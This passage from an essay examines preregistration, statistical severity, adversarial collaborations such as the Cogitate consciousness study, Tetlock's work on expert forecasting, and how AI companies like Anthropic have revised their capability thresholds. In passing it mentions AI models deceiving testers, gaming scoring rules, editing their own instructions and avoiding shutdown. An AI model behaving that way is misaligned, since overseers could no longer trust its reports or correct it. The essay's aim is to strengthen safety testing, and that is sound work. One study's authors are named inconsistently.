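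Rubin's example involves two versions of the t-test, which compares the averages of two groups. Student's version assumes that the values are equally spread out in both groups, and Welch's does not. A researcher registers Student's test, finds that the spreads differ, and sensibly changes to Welch's. But if we imagine repeating the study many times with new samples, the procedure now includes two tests, and other samples would call for further changes that nobody has foreseen. If each of *k* independent tests has a 5 per cent chance of finding an effect that isn't there, the chance that at least one does so is

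1 − 0.95^k

or about 14 per cent for three tests. Since nobody knows *k*, Rubin concludes that nobody can calculate the error rate of an adjustable plan, so registering it tells readers no more about severity than not registering it. His argument applies even to a study that followed its plan exactly, if the researchers would have changed the plan had their data looked different.

Rubin is right that the exact rate is unknown, but his formula describes something close to the worst case, in which a researcher runs every test and counts any positive result. A researcher who changes tests because of unequal spreads uses only one test on each sample. Suppose the researcher changes tests in a fifth of samples, and each test gives a false positive in 5 per cent of the samples where the researcher uses it. The overall rate is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 5, which is still 5 per cent. It rises if the researcher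 tends to change tests in the samples where the new one gives the desired result.

The reason for a change therefore matters a great deal. Mayo and the statistician David Cox argue that researchers need to adjust the error rate if they switch to a different form of an analysis because it gives a more significant result. No adjustment seems necessary if they switch because the data fit the new form's assumptions better. Rubin replies that a change may do both, and readers would then have to know the researcher's motive. This is a serious difficulty for safety claims, because correcting a faulty test often improves both the measurement and the developer's result, as OpenAI's new scoring rule did. One remedy is to give the decision to an adjudicator who has not seen how the change affects the score.

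Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, argues that deviating from a plan can increase the severity of a test as well as reduce it. He lists five situations in which researchers may need to deviate: unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing information, violations of untested assumptions, and the discovery that an auxiliary assumption is false. Suppose a registered program for scoring deception counts every empty answer as honest. A model could then pass by leaving every answer empty. Correcting the program would deviate from the plan but make the test harder for a deceptive model to pass.

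According to Rubin, Lakens wants readers to judge a deviation by which other analyses would have been defensible and what results they would have given. In a dispute over scoring, the developer would therefore publish the result under both rules. Rubin objects that this approach does not account for the changes that other samples might have required. That is a gap if severity means how a procedure performs over endless repetitions. But someone deciding whether to trust a particular result learns a good deal if it holds under every reasonable scoring rule.

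Rubin also has a more basic objection: registration was never necessary for severity in Popper's sense. Popper measured the severity of a test by dividing the probability of the evidence given both the hypothesis and background knowledge by its probability given background knowledge alone. Anyone can assess this afterwards, whatever the researcher intended. Popper expected scientists to be biased and relied on their rivals to correct them. This works well when rivals can repeat an experiment, but less well for an unreleased AI model, since often only the developer can test it and knows which tests were run. The developer can then publish the best of twenty attempts, and readers can mistake it for a risky prediction that succeeded.

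In Error Statistics' *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), Mayo agrees with Lakens that severity is the reason for preregistering. An unplanned analysis is therefore acceptable whenever it is still a severe test. Her example is a search through an entire DNA database for a match with a criminal's DNA. Nobody named the suspect beforehand, and the search involves a huge number of comparisons, but a match is still excellent evidence if false matches are extremely rare.

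For the same reason, one unmistakable case of deception refutes the claim that a predictor never deceives, even if a tester tried thousands of prompts to find it. But we learn almost nothing from an advocate who tries as many prompts and publishes only the ones where the predictor was honest.

Statisticians also disagree about whether a plan has to specify when testing will stop. Suppose the claim is that a model deceives testers in fewer than 1 per cent of trials, and the true rate is 2 per cent. If the developer commits to 1,000 trials, the model has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of scoring below the limit. If the developer can also stop after the first 100 trials when none of them is deceptive, the chance of an apparent success rises to at least 13 per cent, and further opportunities to stop increase it. Mayo considers this a strong reason to take the stopping rule into account, and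 notes that many Bayesian statisticians regard the rule as irrelevant once the data have been collected.

Both positions are compatible with fixing the rule for a revision tripwire. Someone who updates a stated confidence with Bayes' rule, using honest probabilities and all the data, cannot expect to gain confidence by choosing when to stop. But many safety commitments use a pass mark instead, which a developer who controls the number of trials can exploit. Selective reporting is a problem for both methods.

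Researchers can also reduce the uncertainty that worries Rubin by registering more of their decisions. Lakens and his colleagues suggest that a plan should ideally include code that analyses the data and evaluates the result automatically. When the plan has to change, researchers can record the change before they continue. Meta-Research Center's *Multi-Stage Registration* describes an imaginary researcher who recruited extra participants and removed some data, both before running any analysis. He disclosed this, but readers had to take his word for the timing. With multi-stage registration, he could have documented when, why and how he changed the plan. An amendment rule for a safety claim could require the same record and keep the old version next to the new one.

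Keeping perfectly to a registered plan can still have drawbacks. Rubin warns that people who have registered a procedure may become attached to it and ignore better tests. He also thinks that a registered prediction can receive too much credit when it was only a lucky guess. A paradigm's advocates should therefore explain why their theory leads to the prediction and how likely the predicted result would be if the theory were false.

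### Preregistering experiments on AI systems

AI researchers have even more opportunities to select favorable results, because trying another version of an experiment takes seconds and costs very little. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* illustrates this with a simulation of anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. The simulation covered 2,430 versions of the experiment, which differed in the model, the wording and the treatment of extreme answers, among other things. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present them as a check on the result.

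Some economists find it "hard to see what the benefit would be" of registering an experiment that takes a dollar and 30 seconds. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* replies that the expense of experiments used to discourage researchers from searching for a convenient result, and that registration has to replace that restraint. Researchers already widely accept registration for reviews of existing literature, which are also very easy to redo.

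One advantage of low costs is that outsiders can rerun an experiment with new prompts if the model is public. A successful rerun by a critic may be more convincing than any registered plan. But critics rarely have the time or money to explore all the alternatives, and published code shows only the version that the researchers kept. Critics usually cannot rerun anything on an unreleased model.

Another objection is that a team could cheat by running hundreds of versions of an experiment, finding one that works, and registering that one as its plan. To discourage this, the template requires researchers to disclose earlier attempts, and they must also confirm that they have not begun collecting data. They can still lie, but the written statement makes lying riskier. Safety claims about AI paradigms are better protected because they concern systems that do not exist yet. If an advocate registers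 a prediction about the next, larger predictor before anyone trains it, experiments on the old one cannot reveal the result.

Any single version of an experiment is also somewhat arbitrary. Researchers can deal with this by registering a range of models and prompts, along with a rule for combining the results, such as taking the average or the worst case. The choice of rule matters for safety because a model with a low average rate of deception can still deceive people often in one common situation.

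Machine learning researchers already have a safeguard, which is to set some data aside and use it only once, to test the finished model. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) explains why this is not always enough. In one study of how far posts spread on social media, researchers could predict with almost 100 per cent accuracy whether a post would get at least ten re-posts, mainly because few posts do. When they used the same data to predict the number of re-posts, their model explained only about 35 per cent of the variation. Either result would have been a valid score on unseen data, but they suggest very different things about how predictable the spread is.

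Hofman and colleagues propose that researchers register their plans once before training, when they define the problem, the measure of success and the comparison methods, and again before they use the test data. Machine learning researchers tried the registration form on a practice problem and described the experience in interviews. Several might have produced biased estimates without it. This is encouraging, but a small set of interviews cannot establish how well the method works in general.

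### Two registered safety studies

The plan for *Safety Under Scaffolding* ran into several of the problems above. David Gringras registered the study, including a rule that a difference of less than two percentage points would count as equivalence, and then ran 60,112 scored evaluations of six models, with and without three kinds of scaffold. One scaffold lowered measured safety by 0.8 points. This was statistically significant in so large a sample, so a critic of scaffolds could have reported a significant decline and a supporter could have called it trivial. Under the registered rule, it counted as equivalence. A different scaffold, which splits up a question and sends the pieces to separate copies of the model, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points.

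The plan also contained a mistake. Some of the registered questions were meant to measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but Gringras realised that they tested only factual recall. He registered an addendum with a proper sycophancy test and kept the original questions as a comparison unrelated to safety. Lakens defends this kind of deviation. The new test could detect sycophancy, which the original questions could not, and readers can see both.

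After the main results, Gringras suspected that the 7.3-point decline came more from the format of the questions than from the models, since the scaffold often removed the multiple-choice options. He fixed the design of a further experiment to test this before collecting its data, but labelled it exploratory because the idea came from earlier results. Switching otherwise identical questions from multiple-choice to open answers typically changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points. In Lakatos's terms, blaming the format was progressive, because the experiment could have shown that the format made no difference.

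Registration could not fix two weaknesses in the study. First, the averages hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy test, the question-splitting scaffold made one model's score 16.8 points worse and another's 18.8 points better. Second, Gringras used one of the six tested models as his main tool for building the evaluation software. He reported that the main finding held without that model, and asked for an independent team to repeat the work with different tools.

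*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026), a study of AI agents that edit their own instructions, provides an unusually complete record of registered predictions. Before each round of the study, the researchers fixed their predictions and analysis code and computed a hash of the files, a short string that changes if anyone alters the contents. They then used the fixed code to determine whether each prediction had held.

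| Outcome | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Held | 113 |
| Failed | 49 |
| Held in part | 9 |
| Could not be scored | 6 |
| Total | 177 |

Few safety papers report 49 failed predictions, and the record makes the successes more believable. But So and colleagues did not make all of their predictions blind. They disclose that they finalised two amendments and one further set after seeing related outcomes, and that they developed one of their main explanations after an earlier prediction had failed. Of the predictions they did make blind, 64 per cent held. A hash proves only that a file has not changed, so readers who want to be sure of the date need a copy that someone else received at the time.

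The total also treats every prediction as equally important. Of the 14 tests that So and colleagues identify as behind their main claims, only seven held. Among the seven that failed, the effect was in the predicted direction but too small in three, and stronger than predicted in two. In the other two, a safeguard worked less well than expected. They conclude that none of the failures reverses a claim. That may be fair, but the fixed code could determine only whether a prediction had held, not what its failure meant for the paper's argument. A paradigm safety claim also needs a rule for interpreting failures, such as how far confidence will fall if three of five predictions fail.

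### What AI developers could be asked to report

These two studies were academic papers, but the results that matter most for policy usually appear in the reports that companies publish with new models. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for what these reports should contain, which they wrote after consulting 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. The standard covers tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, though they think other fields could adapt it fairly easily.

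The STREAM checklist includes an item on whether a report gives "falsification" conditions for its conclusions, such as the conclusion that a model is safe to release, and states whether the developer registered those conditions. Another item covers which results would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent. The checklist also covers predictions about near-term performance, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any notable disagreements about what the results mean.

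A developer that answered all these questions would supply many parts of a revision tripwire. However, the standard covers only the quality of reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues say explicitly that it does not evaluate the tests themselves or the conclusions that companies draw from them. A report has to state whether the conditions were registered, so a company could apparently comply by answering "no". It could also choose a falsification condition that almost no model would meet. The conclusions also concern only one model, and no item on the checklist covers what a bad result would mean for a developer's broader beliefs, such as the belief that models with readable reasoning are easier to oversee.

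Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, require a list of every claim in a paper that an advanced model is safe enough or adequately protected. For each claim, the researchers would state its scope and the materials that others need to check it. If they could not show these materials even to confidential reviewers, they could no longer use the claim to justify releasing a model. The proposal is about reproducibility, but the list would be a convenient place to add the observation that would refute each claim and the date the researchers named it.

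Secrecy is a more serious obstacle to preregistration in AI safety than in psychology. The online post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* considers a public registry linked to a journal that would publish negative results. It notes that the registry would lack private research, that some plans might reveal dangerous ideas, and that reviewing the work would take time people could spend on research. It concludes that a full registry is probably not worth the effort and suggests more modest steps, such as small grants for writing up negative results.

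Some of these objections are weaker for a short list of predictions about a paradigm than for a registry of every experiment. A group may need only five or ten predictions, and most could be public. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in their report. The same body could receive a sealed prediction before a test and open it afterwards.

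Somebody would still have to compare the prediction with the result. In medicine, the COMPare team did this, but journals did not publish most of the letters it sent them. An opponent who had helped write the plan would have more reason to make the comparison and would be harder to ignore.

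## Experiments designed jointly by rivals, and how the losing side responds

In an *adversarial collaboration*, researchers with opposing theories design an experiment together. Before anyone collects data, they agree on the method, what each theory predicts and which results would count as a failure. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term. In an early example from 2001, he and his opponent Ralph Hertwig worked with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, recommends the method because so many scientific disputes remain unresolved. An opponent is also likely to notice a vague prediction or an easy pass mark that researchers working alone might miss.

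### The Cogitate study

One of the largest adversarial collaborations so far compared two theories of how brain activity produces conscious experience. According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as a unified whole, and its proponents expect to find the relevant network mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays an important part in the broadcast. The Cogitate Consortium began planning the test in 2018 with leading proponents of both theories, including Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch for IIT and Stanislas Dehaene for GNWT.

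The results appeared in *Nature* seven years later, in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like symbols, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and had to spot a few specified targets. The researchers scanned 120 people with functional MRI, measured the brain's magnetic fields in 102 others, and recorded from electrodes already implanted in 34 patients with epilepsy. Teams with no commitment to either theory collected and analysed the data. For the MRI and magnetic-field data, they developed their analysis on a third of the data and then ran it on the rest.

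The two sides registered three pairs of predictions.

| Question | IIT | GNWT | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain represent what a person sees? | Mainly at the back; prefrontal signals add nothing | In the prefrontal cortex as well | Type of picture in both places; orientation almost only at the back |
| How does it maintain the experience? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | Brief prefrontal bursts when the picture appears and disappears | Lasting activity at the back; no prefrontal burst at disappearance |
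| Which areas synchronise? | Visual areas at the back, throughout the experience | Prefrontal and visual areas, briefly | Neither pattern on the registered measure |

To test the predictions about location, the researchers trained software to work out from brain activity what a person was seeing. Using data from implanted electrodes, it distinguished faces from objects with over 95 per cent accuracy at the back of the brain and about 70 per cent in the prefrontal cortex. It could also identify which way a face was turned, but only from activity at the back of the brain. Magnetic measurements gave a faint prefrontal signal for orientation, with 35 per cent accuracy compared with 33 per cent for guessing, but this signal may have leaked from elsewhere. The plan classed this prediction as non-critical for IIT, so a failure would have counted less against it.

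GNWT did worst on its prediction about how the brain maintains an experience. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted bursts at both the appearance and the disappearance of a picture. The same analysis found that pattern in ten electrodes elsewhere, and the prefrontal cortex responded strongly when pictures appeared, so the failure is hard to attribute to the instruments. IIT passed, but under a lenient rule that required lasting activity for just one feature of the picture. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain tracked how long a picture lasted, and the signal for a face's orientation faded after half a second even when the face stayed on the screen.

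IIT's clearest failure was on synchronisation. Its proponents had expected visual areas at the back of the brain to stay synchronised throughout an experience, but the researchers found only early, brief synchrony at the wrong frequencies. GNWT's prediction also failed on the registered measure, though an exploratory analysis using a different measure did find brief links between prefrontal and visual areas at about the time GNWT predicted.

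The consortium declined to name a winner. It published its own assessment alongside replies from each side and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

### Which replies the rivals had allowed for

The published plan left proponents several ways to defend a theory whose predictions failed. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, sorted possible results into positive, negative, and negative but less conclusive because the methods might be at fault. IIT's proponents can place the missing synchrony in this last category, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. This defense is reasonable because both sides knew about such limits beforehand. It also implies that better coverage should reveal the synchrony.

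The plan also described IIT's expectation about the back of the brain as an "auxiliary prediction". Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that proponents of either theory can give up a claim about a brain region and keep the mathematical or computational core, which nobody can yet test directly. In September 2023, after the consortium had announced its first results, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. One of their objections was that the experiment had tested predictions with little logical connection to the theory's core. If they were right, IIT's successful and failed predictions were both weak evidence about the theory.

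GNWT's proponents could reply more specifically that participants did not notice the pictures disappearing. Melloni and colleagues wrote that the workspace should respond to a picture's disappearance "if this offset is consciously detected". A separate memory test confirmed that participants had seen the pictures, but not that they had noticed them disappear. However, the registered pass mark did not include the condition about conscious detection. Ferrante and colleagues also argue that a change from a face to a blank screen is a clear change in conscious experience, which the workspace should have responded to somehow.

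Other changes appeared only after the results. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan a similar test on macaques and mice. Their co-authors include Koch, Tononi and Lionel Naccache, a long-standing proponent of GNWT, but not Dehaene. The group writes that a response at disappearance is "not a direct prediction of GNWT", because it depends on awareness of the disappearance. The earlier proviso thus becomes a reason to give the result little weight. In the new pass criteria, GNWT has only a "weak theoretical commitment" to such a response.

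They also changed what GNWT predicts between a picture's appearance and disappearance. In the 2023 version, the workspace could go quiet and store the information in a "non-conscious silent state". The 2026 version predicts active, sustained maintenance for as long as the person remains conscious of the picture. The new version may be a better theory, but if the prefrontal cortex falls silent while someone is still looking at a picture, that now counts against GNWT, whereas the old version allowed it. The table of pass criteria covers GNWT's predictions about prefrontal timing only around a picture's appearance and disappearance, so the theory could pass without anyone checking the new claim.

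The new protocol's summary of the first study also presents GNWT's results favorably. It lists the brief links between prefrontal and visual areas as support, without mentioning that they came from the exploratory measure and that the registered measure had supported neither theory. We can see all this only because the 2023 predictions are public.

Gibbons and colleagues published the revised predictions in advance and added a test that GNWT could clearly fail. They will disrupt the prefrontal cortex in some trials and check whether the posterior parietal cortex, another area important to GNWT, still carries information about what the animal perceives. If the information there is unaffected, GNWT fails. By Lakatos's standard, a revision is legitimate if it exposes the theory to new risks. But both theories can pass this test at once. GNWT predicts that the disruption will change how accurately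 software can read the parietal signal, and that in mice accuracy will fall. IIT predicts that accuracy will stay above chance for signals from parietal or sensory areas. If accuracy fell from 90 to 70 per cent, where guessing gives 50, both sides could claim success.

A disappointing result can also reveal a problem with the measurements. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the more important lesson of Cogitate is about the measurements, because other theories of consciousness share some of the predictions. A successful prediction about the prefrontal cortex would have supported those theories too. Safety researchers have the same problem if a low deception rate could result equally well from a paradigm's design, careful fine-tuning or a model too weak to deceive anyone.

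### How experts defend failed forecasts

Scientists who reinterpret a test they lost are behaving like other experts. Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. He reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In part of this research, he asked specialists how likely various outcomes were, such as the Communist Party still ruling the Soviet Union in five years or Canada breaking up. After the deadline, he asked them to recall their estimates and to say how far they agreed with several possible explanations of what had happened.

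Experts whose forecasts had failed agreed much more with explanations that protected their original views. Some who had expected the Soviet regime to survive pointed out that the hardliners' 1991 coup had nearly succeeded. Those who had expected Canada to break up could point to the 1995 referendum on Quebec's independence, which failed by about one percentage point. Tetlock called such replies belief-system defences, and there are close counterparts in arguments about AI.

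| Defence | Possible version for an AI paradigm |
|---|---|
| The conditions for my forecast were not met | "It was never a pure predictor" |
| Something from outside interfered | "Another company's training data contaminated the model" |
| I was almost right | "It deceived testers in only 3 per cent of trials" |
| Only the timing was off | "Deception will fall in the next, larger version" |
| It was the right mistake to make | "It is better to overestimate a danger" |
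| Nobody could have predicted this | "Neural networks are too complicated to forecast" |

Some of these defences are true. The Quebec referendum was close, and expecting independence did not prove that an expert knew nothing about Canada. But by the same reasoning, experts who correctly predicted that Canada would stay together were almost wrong, and people whose forecasts succeeded seldom reasoned this way. Tetlock subtitled a 1998 paper on these defences "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right".

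Experts also misremembered their forecasts, recalling higher probabilities for the actual outcome than they had given. People who believe they predicted a result have no reason to change their minds. A dated record of the forecast can correct the memory, though it does not stop someone from saying the timing was off.

In another part of the research, Tetlock asked experts how confident they were in their own view of a situation, how probable an outcome was if that view was correct, and how probable it was if a rival view was correct. He could then compare each expert's later confidence with the figure implied by their earlier answers. Suppose an expert is 70 per cent confident, and gives an outcome a probability of 0.2 under their own view and 0.6 under the rival's. If the outcome occurs, Bayes' rule lowers their confidence to about 44 per cent. When the outcome favoured the rival view, experts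 tended to lower their confidence less than they should have, especially those who explained most events with one big idea. Stating the probabilities in advance did not make these experts follow them, so a revision tripwire should also state the revised confidence in advance, rather than leave the losing side to supply it afterwards.

AI researchers have less excuse than political forecasters for leaving a defence of a failed prediction untested. Forecasters can't rerun the 1991 Soviet coup with more competent plotters, but AI researchers can often retrain a model without the supposed contamination, or test the next version.

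### A collaboration on the risk from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, tried the method on a dispute about AI. In its 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists and generalist forecasters had disagreed widely about threats to humanity. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, and it published the results the following year as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group consisted of specialists, while the sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. By the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, compared with 0.12 per cent for the sceptics.

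Weeks of discussion did not bring the two groups substantially closer. The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. The institute scored each question by how much its answer could be expected to change a person's estimate. In an example published with the institute's data, an imaginary participant called Eve puts the risk at 3 per cent and sees a 15 per cent chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030. Her estimate would stay at 3 per cent even if the attack happened, so the question scores zero for her.

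With a useful question, by contrast, either answer would change the person's estimate. Suppose someone whose estimate is 20 per cent sees a 30 per cent chance of a "yes", and would move to 34 per cent after a "yes" and 14 per cent after a "no". The average, weighted by the chance of each answer, is still 20 per cent, as it has to be. Stating these revisions in advance is much like setting a tripwire, except that nobody promised to accept the revised figures.

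One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Resolving one of the study's top cruxes was expected to narrow the gap between the groups, roughly twenty percentage points, by about one point. Such questions need careful wording. One reader of the report asked whether the AI would have to break into private computing clusters and run across them, which would take a team of human engineers and is much harder than the other criteria.

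Measuring the gap in percentage points makes the sceptics look more stubborn than they may be. A sceptic whose estimate rose tenfold, from 0.12 to 1.2 per cent, would narrow the gap by only about one point. To reach 20 per cent, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times more probable if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. A failure on the demanding test in the earlier example had a ratio of 14 to 1, so two fully independent failures of that kind would give 196 to 1, which is almost enough. The participants could not find a near-term question that came close.

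The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median of 30 per cent and the concerned group 40 per cent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) described this agreement as surprising. The agreement suggests that the groups differed mainly over how quickly AI would become dangerous and how well people would respond, and no test of a current model can settle either question.

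The study had only 22 participants, so we cannot infer from it how AI researchers in general would respond. The participants also compared forecasts rather than running an experiment, so neither side had to respond to a result. The peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), presents the project as a study of the limits of adversarial collaboration. The project still suggests that more discussion is unlikely to resolve a dispute when the two sides expect much the same events over the next few years.

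### Public tests and bets about AI safety

Several people have proposed more public versions. *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* argues that the subject is suitable because opinions on it are polarised. Under a more detailed proposal, two opponents, such as Yudkowsky and LeCun, would find an experiment for which they predict different results, and a team with members from both camps would run it. The opponents would bet publicly on the result and agree beforehand that the loser will concede.

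A bet discourages vague claims and gives some evidence of what a person believes. A critic who bets at even odds that the next predictor will deceive its testers in more than 1 per cent of trials presumably thinks this more likely than not. But losing a bet does not oblige anyone to abandon a theory. In 1998, Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. He conceded in 2023, and Nautilus linked the concession to the Cogitate results. The bet was about the field's progress, not IIT, and Koch remains a proponent of IIT.

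Bets also need an adjudicator. In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet one of his readers that within three years an AI would be able to draw several very specific scenes. He declared victory three months later, using pictures with robots in place of people because the image model did not generate humans. He withdrew the claim after objections, then declared victory again in 2025 with a better model. The early dispute was about whether a robot counted as a person, which nobody had settled in advance, and terms used in safety claims, such as "deception", are much harder to define.

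Even if the losing side doesn't concede, a public test can inform funders, regulators and young researchers choosing a field, who have less to lose by changing their minds. A common objection is that better experiments may persuade nobody, since few public sceptics of AI risk have changed their position because of an experiment. Tetlock's findings give this objection some support. There are exceptions, such as Yoshua Bengio, who became much more worried in 2023 after ChatGPT showed how quickly AI was improving. But ChatGPT was a commercial product, not a safety experiment.

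Companies have another reason to refuse, which is that they have little to gain from a public test they might fail embarrassingly. They will tend to agree only to tests that they expect to pass or that would not matter much. Advocates of a new paradigm have more to gain. LawZero, for instance, needs to persuade people that Scientist AI is safer than existing systems, and passing a test that its critics had helped to design would be far more convincing than passing one of its own.

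### What would have to change for AI paradigms

IIT and GNWT made predictions about the same brains, and both sides accepted the same instruments. Rival AI paradigms may lack a shared measure. Testers can ask an LLM whether it followed its instructions and catch it lying, but a world model that moves a robot arm cannot lie in words. To compare the two, the rivals could have both systems carry out the same household tasks in a simulation, with some actions forbidden. This would show which system breaks rules more often, but it would test for deception only if the tasks included opportunities to conceal a broken rule.

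The systems may also differ greatly in ability. Suppose that, in 100 attempts, a prototype world model completes 20 tasks and commits one rule violation, while an LLM agent completes 90 tasks and commits three. The prototype's violation rate is lower per attempt (1 per cent against 3 per cent) but higher per completed task (5 per cent against 3.3 per cent). Each side will prefer the calculation that favours it, so they need to choose one before the test. They could also compare the prototype with an older or smaller LLM that completes about as many tasks, or measure how each system's violation rate changes as it improves. Measuring the trend would suit Bengio's claim about Scientist AI.

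A neutral team also needs access to the systems. Cogitate's teams could recruit their own participants, but the most capable AI models belong to companies that can refuse access or change a model halfway through a study. The rivals would have to agree on fixed versions and arrange continued access for the testers. A seven-year study would be far too long, since developers could replace both systems several times in that period. AI tests are cheap enough to repeat on each new version, with the same pass marks.

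The rivals would also have to decide who can speak for a paradigm. Dehaene agreed to predictions on behalf of GNWT, but other proponents still stated the theory differently three years later. About forty researchers signed the 2025 paper on readable reasoning, and none of them can commit everyone who builds reasoning models. An adversarial collaboration can bind only the people who sign it, so the agreement should list each signer and the confidence they would hold after each possible result. A company has more authority over its own models and can promise to stop training or withhold a release.

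## How AI companies have applied and rewritten their capability thresholds

Several AI companies have promised to delay or withhold models that are too capable for their safeguards. By December 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed frameworks of capability thresholds, and sixteen companies had announced plans for similar frameworks. Models have since come close to some of these thresholds and crossed at least one, so we can see what companies do when a written safety commitment becomes hard to keep.

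Capability threshold frameworks commit a company to safeguards, not to beliefs about a paradigm. But like anyone else who makes a safety claim, a company that sets its own thresholds can avoid its commitment by changing the wording, choosing the test or interpreting an unclear result in its own favor.

### From a dangerous capability to a required safeguard

An if-then commitment specifies a dangerous capability, a test that can detect it, and a safeguard that the developer must have in place by the time the capability appears. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests how to choose the capability. There should be a plausible way for it to cause a catastrophe, with a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. It should require safeguards that are hard to build, since developers can adopt easy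 ones right away. It should also be a capability that might appear fairly soon. His six candidates include advising a non-expert on making a biological weapon, finding valuable software vulnerabilities much faster, making professional persuasion much cheaper, and automating AI research.

Karnofsky thought the companies' own thresholds left too much room for interpretation. For example, one threshold in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was a model "capable of significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats". If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 2 to 4 per cent, one evaluator could call this significant because the chance had doubled, and another could call it negligible because 96 per cent of novices would still fail.

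To narrow the disagreement, Karnofsky proposes pairing each threshold with a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through an entire harmless laboratory task that is as difficult as making a weapon. Developers could then design tests that are easier to run and that measure skills the limit eval requires. A model that fails those tests needs no further testing. If a model passes the limit eval, no practical test remains that could show it to be safe, and Karnofsky argues that the developer should act as though it may well have the capability.

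Biological risk has been harder to test than this scheme assumes. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. A limit eval that takes a year is of limited use if the company releases a new model every few months.

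### Anthropic's changes before 2026

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development and procedures for updating the frameworks among the features that company frameworks share. A halting condition does little to constrain a company that can remove or weaken it just before it applies.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required higher levels for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic has recorded the main changes since then in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and in dated notes on each version.

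| Version | Old requirement | Replacement | How near the limit was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Stronger safeguards for a model that can replicate and adapt on its own | More testing and faster preparation | Anthropic said no model had reached a harmful threshold |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Tests specified in advance | An argument that the model is far enough from each threshold | As above |
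| 2.1 (March 2025) | Define tests for the next level by the time models reach the current one | Review all thresholds after each upgrade of safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards began two months later |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | ASL-3 security covers all but the most sophisticated state-backed insiders | Excludes all sophisticated or state-backed insiders | ASL-3 safeguards began the same month |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Public goals, risk reports, and delays that depend on competitors | Two weeks after Anthropic called its AI research threshold hard to rule out |
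| 3.4 (July 2026) | Unclear whether AI-driven research gains count when overall progress is steady | They do not count | Unclear |

Anthropic gave a reason for every change, and most of the reasons are sensible. It stopped specifying tests in advance because fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too strict, and because its best tests changed often. It dropped the promise to define the next level's tests because dangerous capabilities do not develop in distinct levels. It excluded more insiders from the threats its security standard covers because few employees could steal a model, and because the danger at that level came mainly from many users bypassing the safeguards.

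The timing is less reassuring, because Anthropic withdrew the promise two months before it activated ASL-3. The original promise would have required it to have tests for ASL-4 by the time it had models at ASL-3. The argument about insiders would have been just as good a year earlier. The version that withdrew the promise did, however, add detail about more distant thresholds.

Changes made as models approach a threshold are not by themselves good evidence of bad faith. A company learns most about a threshold at that point, so honest corrections would cluster there too. The direction of the changes is more informative, because honest corrections should sometimes make requirements stricter. Anthropic added thresholds for capabilities that were still some way off, such as AI research in 2024 and help for state weapons programmes in 2025, but as its models got closer to a threshold, its changes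 mostly loosened the requirements.

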